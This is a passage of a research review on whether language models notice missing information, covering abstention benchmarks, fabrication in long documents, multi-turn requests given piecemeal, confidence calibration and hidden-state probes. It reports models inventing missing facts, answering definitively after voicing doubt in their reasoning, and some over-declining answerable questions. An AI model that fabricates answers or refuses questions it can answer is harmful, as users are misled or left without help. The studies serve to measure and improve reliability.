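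The improvement shows that the models' confidence did not reflect something relevant about their contexts, though the monitoring again came from outside the model. Joren and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain by changing a fifth of its training answers to "I don't know". On Musique, the model abstained on about 2% of questions after this training, down from 12% before. Training without the changed answers had cut abstention to zero, so the "I don't know" examples helped, but only slightly.

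### Telling the model to abstain

A much cheaper option is to tell the model to decline when the answer is missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- Supporting: all five passages contain the answer.
- Degraded: three contain the answer, and two are on the subject but lack it.
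- Missing: all five are on the subject but lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

Setiawan made each misleading passage by replacing the answer in a true passage with something of the same type. In a passage about who sang a song, for example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two.

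With an instruction to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 3% of the questions whose answers were missing. But they answered 41.6% of those with a misleading passage, and 63% of these answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan compared five ways of deciding when to answer:

| Method | Questions answered, misleading passage | Questions answered, supporting passages |
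|---|---|---|
| No guidance on abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Reasoning first hardly helped. The two checks against memory caught most of the misleading passages, but they also made the models decline a large share of questions they should have answered.

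Wrong answers in the misleading condition do not show that the models failed to understand the context. These contexts are sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and the models were told to answer only from the context, so a model that understood a false passage would still give the false answer. Without passages, the models answered just 12% of these questions correctly, so they rarely knew enough to notice the false information.

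The models did better when the swap left traces in the text. They abstained on 82% of the misleading HotpotQA questions but only 52% of those from Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name in HotpotQA often breaks a chain of connected facts, creating an inconsistency that a model can detect without having the correct name.

Models also have trouble with passages that openly disagree. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open models on biomedical questions and found that reversing the order of a correct document and a contradictory one changed both the models' answers and their confidence. A model that detected the disagreement and acted on it would hedge in either order.

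### Questions that the text covers only in part

Real documents often answer only part of what a user asks. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot that used three-part questions. A student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score it requires and whether a 70% average is enough, but the reference material covers only the first two. A good reply answers those two and leaves the third open.

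When the prompt included the material but didn't say how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The models could evidently detect most of these gaps. Without the instruction, they seem to have treated the material as a supplement to their training, which is a reasonable interpretation of a prompt that doesn't say otherwise.

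The errors that remained after the instruction were subtler. The models tended to overstate the material, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Haiku's covered answers and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim of some kind, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the figures were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases and did all the hand-checking himself, so the exact rates may not carry over to other material.

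Zhang and Wu's 2026 Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark also goes beyond a yes-or-no label. Mohammadi reports that it grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer, and that the models tested on it answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

### Longer documents

Most of these contexts would fit on a few pages. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on much longer ones, using 172 billion tokens. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so that software could score every reply without a human or a model as judge. Some questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. Any specific answer about something nonexistent is a fabrication.

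With 32,000 tokens of documents and the most favourable settings, the best model fabricated answers to 1.2% of the questions that the documents did not answer, and the median model to about 25%. At 128,000 tokens, fabrication was higher in 19 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths. Overall accuracy, which also covers questions the documents do answer, fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated answers at least 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's rate was 7% at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000.

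In seven models, fabrication instead fell between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though several of these were weak models that were getting worse at everything else. GLM 4.7's fabrication rate fell from 16% to 10%, then rose to 47% at 200,000 tokens.

A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document, but fabricated answers to 53% of questions whose answers were not in the documents. To answer a question about a person in the documents, a model needs to find only one passage, but to establish that the person is absent, it has to check every passage.

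### Confidence with and without a relevant passage

Abstention is a yes-or-no choice, so it can hide changes in confidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured confidence directly in Llama and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked factual questions with no passages, with ten irrelevant ones, or with one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones. One of their measures of confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with the most common answer. They scored it with the Brier score,

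B = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

On English questions, the score was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with only irrelevant passages and 0.026 with one relevant passage. On Chinese questions, the corresponding scores were 0.250, 0.261 and 0.078. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to whether the context contains the information they need.

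But part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one that is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95 gets 0.0475. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Stated confidence followed a different pattern. With one of the prompts, its Brier score on the English questions was 0.445 without passages, 0.139 with irrelevant ones and 0.208 with a relevant one, so the relevant passage improved it less than irrelevant passages did.

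Irrelevant passages also made the models decline questions they could have answered. Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of the questions it knew the answers to when it was given no passages, but about 36% of them when it was given ten irrelevant ones. Joren and colleagues, by contrast, saw abstention fall when they added text. The results are compatible because the studies used different models and questions, and most of the FreshQA contexts were useful while these were not. Together they suggest that whether a model answers depends heavily on the text it is given, sometimes even when it already knows the answer.

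### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models can be very good at recognising missing evidence, at least when the task lists "insufficient evidence" as a possible answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested this with questions about satellite maps, including 12 that the available data couldn't answer. Over three runs of those 12, GPT-6 Astra gave the right response all 36 times, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol 35 times each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 30 times. The older Gemini 3 Flash did so 5 times.

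Some of the strong models also declined too much. Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs on questions that required it to recognise something on a map, against 8.1% for GPT-6 Sol. It abstained in under 1% of runs on questions that called for calculation. Astra declined 25 recognition questions in every run, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra may still have been right to decline them, since it may have been unable to make out what Opus could.

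A high abstention rate can also come from general caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain, and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Astra abstained on 63% of questions when the correct option was present, and its rate rose by only 11 points when that option was replaced. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose by a similar amount, and the average rise across the eight models was 5 points. These questions test knowledge of the Arctic more than reading, because a model has to know the answer to notice that it is missing. But the results show why a test also needs answerable questions, since without them Astra would have appeared excellent at detecting missing answers.

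The choice of answer options also matters. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data that models needed for a set of science tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 still got 85% of the credit for the expected answers, presumably from background knowledge and guessing. When the researchers added an option stating that the data were insufficient, Opus chose it 59% of the time when the data were missing and never when they were complete. Opus could tell the two situations apart quite well, but it had no way to show this in the original format.

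### Missing the gap, or answering despite it

A model that answers a question when its context doesn't contain the answer may not have noticed that the information was missing, or may have noticed and answered anyway. The same ambiguity applies to the models that kept nearly all their answers in Cacioli's tests.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results suggest that it could detect gaps but often didn't mention them. When Joren and colleagues asked it to judge whether the contexts were sufficient, its scores imply that it misjudged only about four of the insufficient ones. When they asked it to answer the questions, it answered 21 of 52 wrongly. It resembles the children in Markman's experiments, who could find contradictions but didn't look for them unprompted. The comparison is imperfect because the rating prompt included an example and instructions to work through the question step by step, so Gemini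 may have formed the judgement only because the prompt required it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some were maths and science test questions with the background information deleted. Others asked about unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when asking how much medicine to give it. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning in writing before they reply abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though they solved more of the answerable problems.

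The models often expressed doubt about the missing information in their written reasoning, but then gave a definite final answer. In some cases the model made up the missing details and used them to solve the problem. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewarded definite answers, which fits the argument that scoring rules encourage guessing. However, doubt expressed in the reasoning does not always reflect real uncertainty. One model had learned to write "Wait" and question itself routinely, and counting the doubt in its reasoning as abstention produced more false alarms on answerable questions.

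Some failures are hard to explain by the model not noticing that information is missing. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question. A model could hardly overlook a missing question, so a habit of always picking an answer is a more likely cause.

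*AgentAbstain* (2026) separates two kinds of failure in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent may go ahead after encountering a reason to stop, or it may never encounter that reason. In tasks where the reason emerged only during the work, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.4% of runs, went ahead after encountering the reason in 17.5%, and never encountered it in 1%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 67.7%, 28.1% and 3.1%. The first kind of failure was more common than the second in all 15 models. But a model can have the information in its context without grasping its significance, so some of the runs in which it went ahead may still be failures of understanding. To find out, researchers have to look for a signal in the model's hidden states, for instance with a probe trained to recognise unanswerable questions.

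## Requests revealed over several turns

Unlike a document that lacks an answer, a user who leaves something out of a request can supply it in the next message. The model therefore has better options than declining, since it can ask for the missing detail, or guess and revise its answer when the detail arrives. To revise well, it has to keep the user's facts separate from its own guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking tasks that models do well when they get the whole request at once and giving the models the same information a piece at a time.

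### Splitting an instruction

The researchers started from existing test questions. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. They split this question into five pieces: when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, that the fight is with his sister, his hourly rate, the target of 60, and the melting. The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the rest can come in any order. Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has every piece except the melting will calculate three hours.

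A language model split and reworded the instructions. To check that nothing was lost, the team gave models all the pieces in one message, in order and then shuffled, and kept an instruction only if the models scored at least 80% as well as on the original. The team then reviewed every instruction by hand.

In the split conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the request and reveals at most one per turn. It chooses a piece that fits what the tested model has just said, so a question about a missing detail should get an answer. Nobody tells the tested model that the request is incomplete. Software scores each full answer and counts the best one, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. This scoring favours the split version, because a model that gets the whole request at once has only one attempt.

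The roughly 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and writing cited summaries of about 20 documents. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original wording, the reworded pieces in a single message, and the pieces over several turns. If a model does well with all the pieces in one message and badly when they arrive separately, the rewording can't explain the difference.

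### What the models lost

The models averaged 95% of their score on the original wording when all the pieces came in one message, and 61% when the pieces were spread over several turns. The abstract reports the latter result as a 39% drop, which is an average of relative losses. For example, GPT-4.1's maths score fell from 91.7 to 70.7, a loss of 21 points, or 23% of the original score. The average score over all models and tasks fell from about 67 to 40 points.

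The first figure in the 2025 version gives the drop as 35%, apparently for the same comparison. This was probably a mistake, because the detailed scores support 39% and Laban and colleagues changed the number to that in their 2026 published version. The introduction to both versions describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match the detailed scores either.

Laban and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. If S is the set of ten scores a model gets on one instruction, they define

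aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

and average both over all instructions. Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable.

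Part of that contrast comes from the measures. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either 0 or 100. On those tasks, any instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If a model goes from solving an instruction every time to solving it four times in ten, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The results still show that models can often complete the split tasks, since some runs succeed.

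In a smaller experiment with complex instructions, splitting the request into just two parts raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. But extra turns do no harm by themselves. When GPT-4o translated a German text two sentences at a time, it did no worse than when it got the whole text at once. Performance seems to suffer when a model has to revise what it has already said. New sentences leave the earlier translation intact, whereas the news about melting snowballs changes the answer.

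### One conversation, step by step

Laban and colleagues print a conversation in which the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without saying what the pastries are. The model assumes four kinds, including a 250-calorie chocolate croissant and a 320-calorie raspberry mille-feuille, and starts calculating.

The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls, and the model adds them to its list as a fifth kind of pastry, guessing 85 calories each. When the user mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model adds them as a sixth kind at 120 calories each. The user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model recalculates the croissant and the other pastries it made up. The user gives 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll, and the model correctly works out 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the rolls. In the last message, the user gives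 450 for a normal muffin. The model works out 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins but doesn't add the rolls, which would give the correct total of 85,000.

The user never says outright that there are no croissants, but talks only about other pastries. The model replaced its guess of 85 calories per roll once the user gave a directly relevant figure, but it kept the invented list for three more turns because no message addressed it.

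A monitor would have had to ask on the first turn which pastries Andrew had made, because the request named none. The model listed its guesses under the heading "Assumptions", which partly acknowledged the gap, but it then continued as if it had the missing information. When the cinnamon rolls came up, it could have compared its list with the user's messages and found that none of the four pastries on it came from the user. By the end, the model had every fact it needed and could have avoided its last mistake by checking its answer against the original request for a total.

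A fixed rule can mark the turn at which the model has enough information to answer a request like this one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses such a rule in a benchmark based on the same method.

Other conversations show similar signs. In the maths and Python tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the final fifth. This gap probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a first attempt that succeeds always comes on the last turn. The length of the programs is better evidence that early guesses remain in later answers. Even correct programs were 27% longer on average when the model had written them over several turns.

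### Recapping the user's messages

If the models were simply losing track of earlier messages, repeating those messages should help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of the tasks. In one, the user restates everything at the end, says the earlier answers were wrong and asks for another attempt. In the other, the user repeats all the earlier pieces with each new one.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
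|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, recap every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. Recapping at every turn recovered less, 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, but it is more practical because a user rarely knows which message will be the last.

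GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces of a request in a new conversation, but 76.6 when it received them as a recap at the end of an old one. The recap also put all the facts in one place, and the model had already been told that its earlier answers were wrong. The old conversation evidently still lowered its score, probably because it contained those answers. Noticing a mistake may therefore not be enough for a model to recover from it, unless the model can also disregard what it has already written. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

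Warning the model barely helped. The team added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average rose from 59.1 to 60.2. In Mohammadi's pilot, one added sentence almost stopped models from making unsupported claims, but it instructed them how to handle missing information, whereas the sentence given to GPT-4o only allowed it to ask.

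### The objection that the users are too passive

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that Laban and colleagues are wrong to blame the model. Training rewards models for being helpful, so when a request is incomplete, it makes sense for them to guess what a typical user would want and answer provisionally. A real user would object to a wrong guess, but the simulated user just adds another fact, which the model may take as confirmation.

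The objection has some basis. The simulated user's instructions describe it as "inherently lazy" and tell it not to be proactive. When Laban and colleagues inspected the conversations, they noticed corrections only rarely. Most people who asked about cinnamon rolls and got a reply about croissants would probably point out the mistake.

Liu and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. They separate working out what the user wants from doing the task:

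P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, R is a reply, and the sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. A model can be excellent at carrying out a clear intention (the first factor) and still fail because the conversation leaves the intention unclear (the second factor). They argue that larger models and better training can't fix this, because the user's short messages leave out information that no model can recover.

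This works for the first few turns but not for the last one. By then the simulated user has supplied every piece, and models given the same pieces in one message score 95% as well as they do on the original request. Training also seems to help a great deal. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used a model's own behaviour on complete requests to train it for requests split over several turns, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 71.7%.

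Their practical proposal is to have a language model read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request, which then goes to the tested model. The rewriter follows rules that another model derived from a handful of failed conversations and the corresponding full instructions. One rule tells it to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The averages over four tasks were:

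| Model | Complete request | Split request | Split, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's average on complete requests as 92.7, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Rewriting recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss. An ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a tool that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

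I don't think these results remove the need to explain a failure of monitoring. The rewriter sees the same conversation as the tested model and often works out what the user wants, so the conversation must contain that information. A language model can extract it when that is its only task. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Pro was good at judging whether documents gave it sufficient context, but often answered even when they didn't.

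Passive users do explain part of the result. An early guess is not a failure of monitoring if the model states the guess and drops it when the user supplies the facts, and a user who objected would make dropping it easier. The size of the loss in real conversations is therefore uncertain. Laban and colleagues expect it to be larger than in their simulation because real conversations are messier, but it could be smaller if real users object to wrong guesses. A direct test would rerun the tasks with a simulated user who objects to wrong guesses, which neither team did.

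### Newer models and users who change their minds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, came closer to such a test. They took 414 of the split tasks and had the user propose a change partway through, then clearly accept or reject it. In a purchase calculation, for example, the user might ask for four bags, suggest two instead, and then decide to stay with four. Only the final answer counted. The averages over eight models were:

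| Version of the request | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No change proposed | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Two clarifying questions added | not tested | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Models did not reliably follow the user's decision, even when it was explicit. When a rejected proposal led to a new error, the wrong answer included the rejected content about 60% of the time. Scores also fell when the proposal and the decision came in a single message, so part of the difficulty is working out which statements still apply, regardless of the number of turns. But the user in these tests corrects their own proposal rather than a guess by the model, so the results don't fully answer the objection about passive users.

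The eight models include several from 2026, and their scores still fell a lot when requests came in pieces. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 61%, GPT-5.6 Luna from 93% to 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 96% to 56%. Python tasks were the exception, with Luna falling only from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek from 98% to 95%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have helped.

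The other losses may be partly an artefact of the test. Five of the eight models, from different developers, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 database queries right, which looks more like a limit set by the test than a coincidence. The single-message version also used the original wording, so this experiment, unlike Laban and colleagues', can't separate the effect of splitting a request from the effect of rewording it. None of the eight models belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 generation, so the results don't show how the newest models would do.

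### Confidence from one turn to the next

A model that monitored its understanding should become less confident when a conversation goes wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (April 2026), using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model a factual question, then tried to persuade it to change its answer, and measured expected calibration error after each turn.

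After a single persuasive message, the error in Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on one set of trivia questions rose from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points when confidence was based on token probabilities, and from 22.0 to 41.7 when the model stated its confidence. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than from wrong to right, and sometimes became more confident as they switched to a wrong answer.

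Here the models dropped answers they should have kept, which is almost the opposite of the pastry conversation, where the model held on to a guess for too long. Making a model more or less likely to change its answers across the board would fix one problem but worsen the other. A good monitor would need to distinguish messages that bring new facts from those that only apply pressure.

The same team trained a probe on the models' hidden states to estimate confidence at each turn. For Llama on the trivia questions, the probe cut the calibration error to 5.0 points on the first turn and 2.3 on the second. The Brier score, which also depends on separating right answers from wrong ones, improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200. The probe may have learned mostly how far accuracy drops after persuasion and less about which answers were wrong.

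Results are more encouraging for cooperative conversations. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used guessing games in which clues to an object or a city build up over several turns. They asked four Llama and Qwen models for a best guess at every turn and measured confidence in several ways. In one, they asked the model whether the clues were enough to make its guess the only correct answer, and used the probability of the "yes" token as the measure of confidence.

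In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 66 points. The difference was about 5 points when the model was asked whether it had enough information. The researchers then replaced some clues with empty exchanges, such as asking whether a hint was valid and being told that it was. The model's average confidence that it had enough information rose from 14% to 28% after a real clue but fell to 3% after an empty exchange, so it was responding to the information and not just to the length of the conversation.

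The method was less reliable in other models. In the same game, Qwen 2.5 72B's confidence that it had enough information fell from 65% to 52% after a real clue, about as much as it fell after an empty exchange.

In these games, accuracy was about the same whether the clues came over several turns or in a single summary. The researchers suggest this is because the games need no complicated arithmetic. But the conversation history also contained the clues without the model's earlier guesses, so the result fits the suspicion that a model's own answers cause much of the drop in accuracy when a request arrives in pieces.

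## Signals of missing information inside the model

If a notice lists no Saturday hours and a model asked about Saturday answers "At nine," the reply doesn't reveal whether the model's hidden states encoded the gap. Researchers can find out by training a probe on those states to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. If the probe correctly identifies unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway, the hidden states contained information about the gap, but it didn't prevent the model from answering.

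### The first demonstration

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) were the first to show this, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, using three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage. Some of the unanswerable questions came from SQuAD 2.0, for which people wrote questions that a passage seems to answer but doesn't. They made others by pairing a question with a similar passage that lacked the answer.

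They scored the models on how well they recognised unanswerable questions, using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores here combine precision, the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged. On SQuAD 2.0, Flan-T5 scored 37.3 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt because it answered most of the questions it should have declined. It scored 91.5 when the prompt hinted that a question might be unanswerable. A probe trained on the model's hidden states for 800 examples scored 89.9 with the ordinary prompt and 89.4 with the hint. The hint therefore changed the model's behavior much more than it changed the information in its hidden states.

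The probe's score of 89.9 on SQuAD 2.0 is much better evidence than its 86.1 on Natural Questions, even though its lead over the model's replies, which scored 5.7, is larger on Natural Questions. In that test set, 69% of the questions were unanswerable, so a method that flagged every question as unanswerable would score 82. On SQuAD 2.0, where half the questions were unanswerable, the same method would score only 67.

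Slobodkin and colleagues also examined the models' less probable replies, using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable replies instead of one. When the top reply was made up, a lower-ranked one was often an admission that the question had no answer.

They also tested whether one model, Flan-UL2, used this information. As the model began its reply, they applied a projection that changes a hidden state as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from reading answerability from it. The model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Flan-UL2 had evidently been relying on something the projection removed, even though it still answered many questions it should have declined. The projection also did some general damage, since the share of answerable questions it answered exactly right fell from 87.1% to 82.0%.

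### A single direction for missing answers

A probe can learn quirks of its training data. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used a simpler method in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. For each layer of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and for several token positions just before the reply, they calculated a steering vector, which is the difference between the average hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions.

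The researchers then added each vector v to the models' hidden states and kept the one that most raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The prompt had told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. To score a new question, the researchers scaled the chosen v to length 1 and took its dot product with the question's hidden state.

On its original dataset, the direction detected 84% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 82% in Gemma, slightly fewer than an ordinary probe (about 87% and 86%). On other datasets, the probe's recall dropped by 30% on average and the direction's by only 7%. Lavi and colleagues read 100 of the direction's errors and attributed 26 to mistakes in the dataset's labels. Luo (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found similar stability with the same kind of direction in Qwen 2.5 7B. Its accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage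 points on a new dataset, and it still did better than asking the model whether its context was sufficient.

Lavi and colleagues also used the direction to steer the models. After they added it at twice its unit length, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. After they subtracted it, the figures were 19.4% and 2.0%.

Steering controls abstention, but the researchers chose the direction because it had that effect. Adding it made the models decline almost every question, so it may represent "reply with *unanswerable*" as much as "the passage lacks the answer". The results after subtracting the direction are more informative. The models still declined unanswerable questions about ten times as often as answerable ones, so either the subtraction was too weak to cancel the signal or some information that the answer was missing reached the reply by another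 route.

### Reasoning models that notice and carry on

Models that reason in writing have more opportunity to notice that information is missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five of them maths problems that lacked essential information, such as the definition of an operation ⊗. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" in such cases. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, did so on 16.9% of 284 such problems. It answered 27.8% anyway, sometimes by making up a missing number. On the other 55.3%, it reached its token limit without a conclusion, often returning repeatedly to the missing information.

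To find out whether the models had recognised that the problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and demanded an answer. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted, but with so many interruptions, one such answer could occur by chance. The researchers therefore also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but the request itself revealed that the problem had no answer.

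Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a probe on 2,000 pairs of problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, passing 80% by the end in most models. The late figures are hard to interpret because a model may already have written that something is missing, and its hidden states would reflect that text.

When the probe indicated a gap, software inserted a warning into the model's reasoning that the question might lack information, along with an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if the model was relying on missing values. The Llama model's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. Qwen3 14B's abstention rate rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, with a similarly small loss of accuracy.

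Most of the gain depended on the wording of the note. When the software forced an early answer without the note, the Llama model abstained 26.1% of the time. The timing also mattered. A simpler trigger, which inserted the note whenever the model's interim answer was "I don't know", raised abstention to 53.1% in the Llama model and to 41.6% in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen model reached 73.9% with the probe as the trigger, so its hidden states indicated missing information much better than its interim answers did.

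### Three reasons a question has no answer

All these results leave open whether there is one signal for unanswerable questions or several. *Knowing When Not to Answer* separates three reasons why a question may be unanswerable, with two datasets for each:

- The question itself leaves something out. SUM and UMWP contain maths problems with missing or defective information.
- The supplied text leaves something out, as in SQuAD 2.0 and Musique.
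- Nobody knows. SelfAware and KUQ include questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters: two each from Qwen and Gemma, plus Ministral 3 and Granite 4.1. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

They compared every probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the question and any passage. It counts each word and gives more weight to rare ones, in the simplest version by

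weight = (times the word occurs in this text) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. This classifier doesn't use the model at all. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be reading nothing more than vocabulary.

On the maths and passage datasets, the probes beat the word counts by 44 to 72 points of AUROC. SUM and Musique contain pairs of nearly identical texts in which only one is answerable, and word counts scored 0.24 and 0.48 on them. A score of 0.24 is worse than guessing, probably because the classifier's training data included the test questions' near-identical partners, which have the opposite label. On SelfAware and KUQ, however, word counts alone reached 0.94. Both datasets take their answerable questions from trivia collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the two kinds differ in style.

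The team then trained probes on one dataset and tested them unchanged on another:

| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| One maths set, then the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and Musique, in either order | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, in either order | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and Musique, in either order | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware, then SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred well between datasets with the same kind of missing information. Transfer between maths and passages depended on the model and the layer, and at worst the probe ranked most questions the wrong way round. Probes for questions that nobody can answer were close to guessing on SUM. The models might represent such questions separately, but the difference shrank in several models once the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that word counts could predict, and they leave the matter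 unresolved. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that also take images, includes a case in which strengthening abstention features turned a wrong answer into an abstention, but the signal again transferred unevenly across sources of unanswerability.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested the influence of vocabulary more fairly. On SelfAware, probes in five small models scored 0.97 to 0.99, but word counts scored 0.87. Wagner then used real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. Because all the questions came from the same forum, word counts scored only 0.59. The trained probes scored 0.69 to 0.73, and a difference of averages like the one Lavi and colleagues used scored 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 in four of them and 0.43 in the fifth. So the hidden states contained more information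 than the models' answers did, but the very high scores on SelfAware exaggerate how much more.

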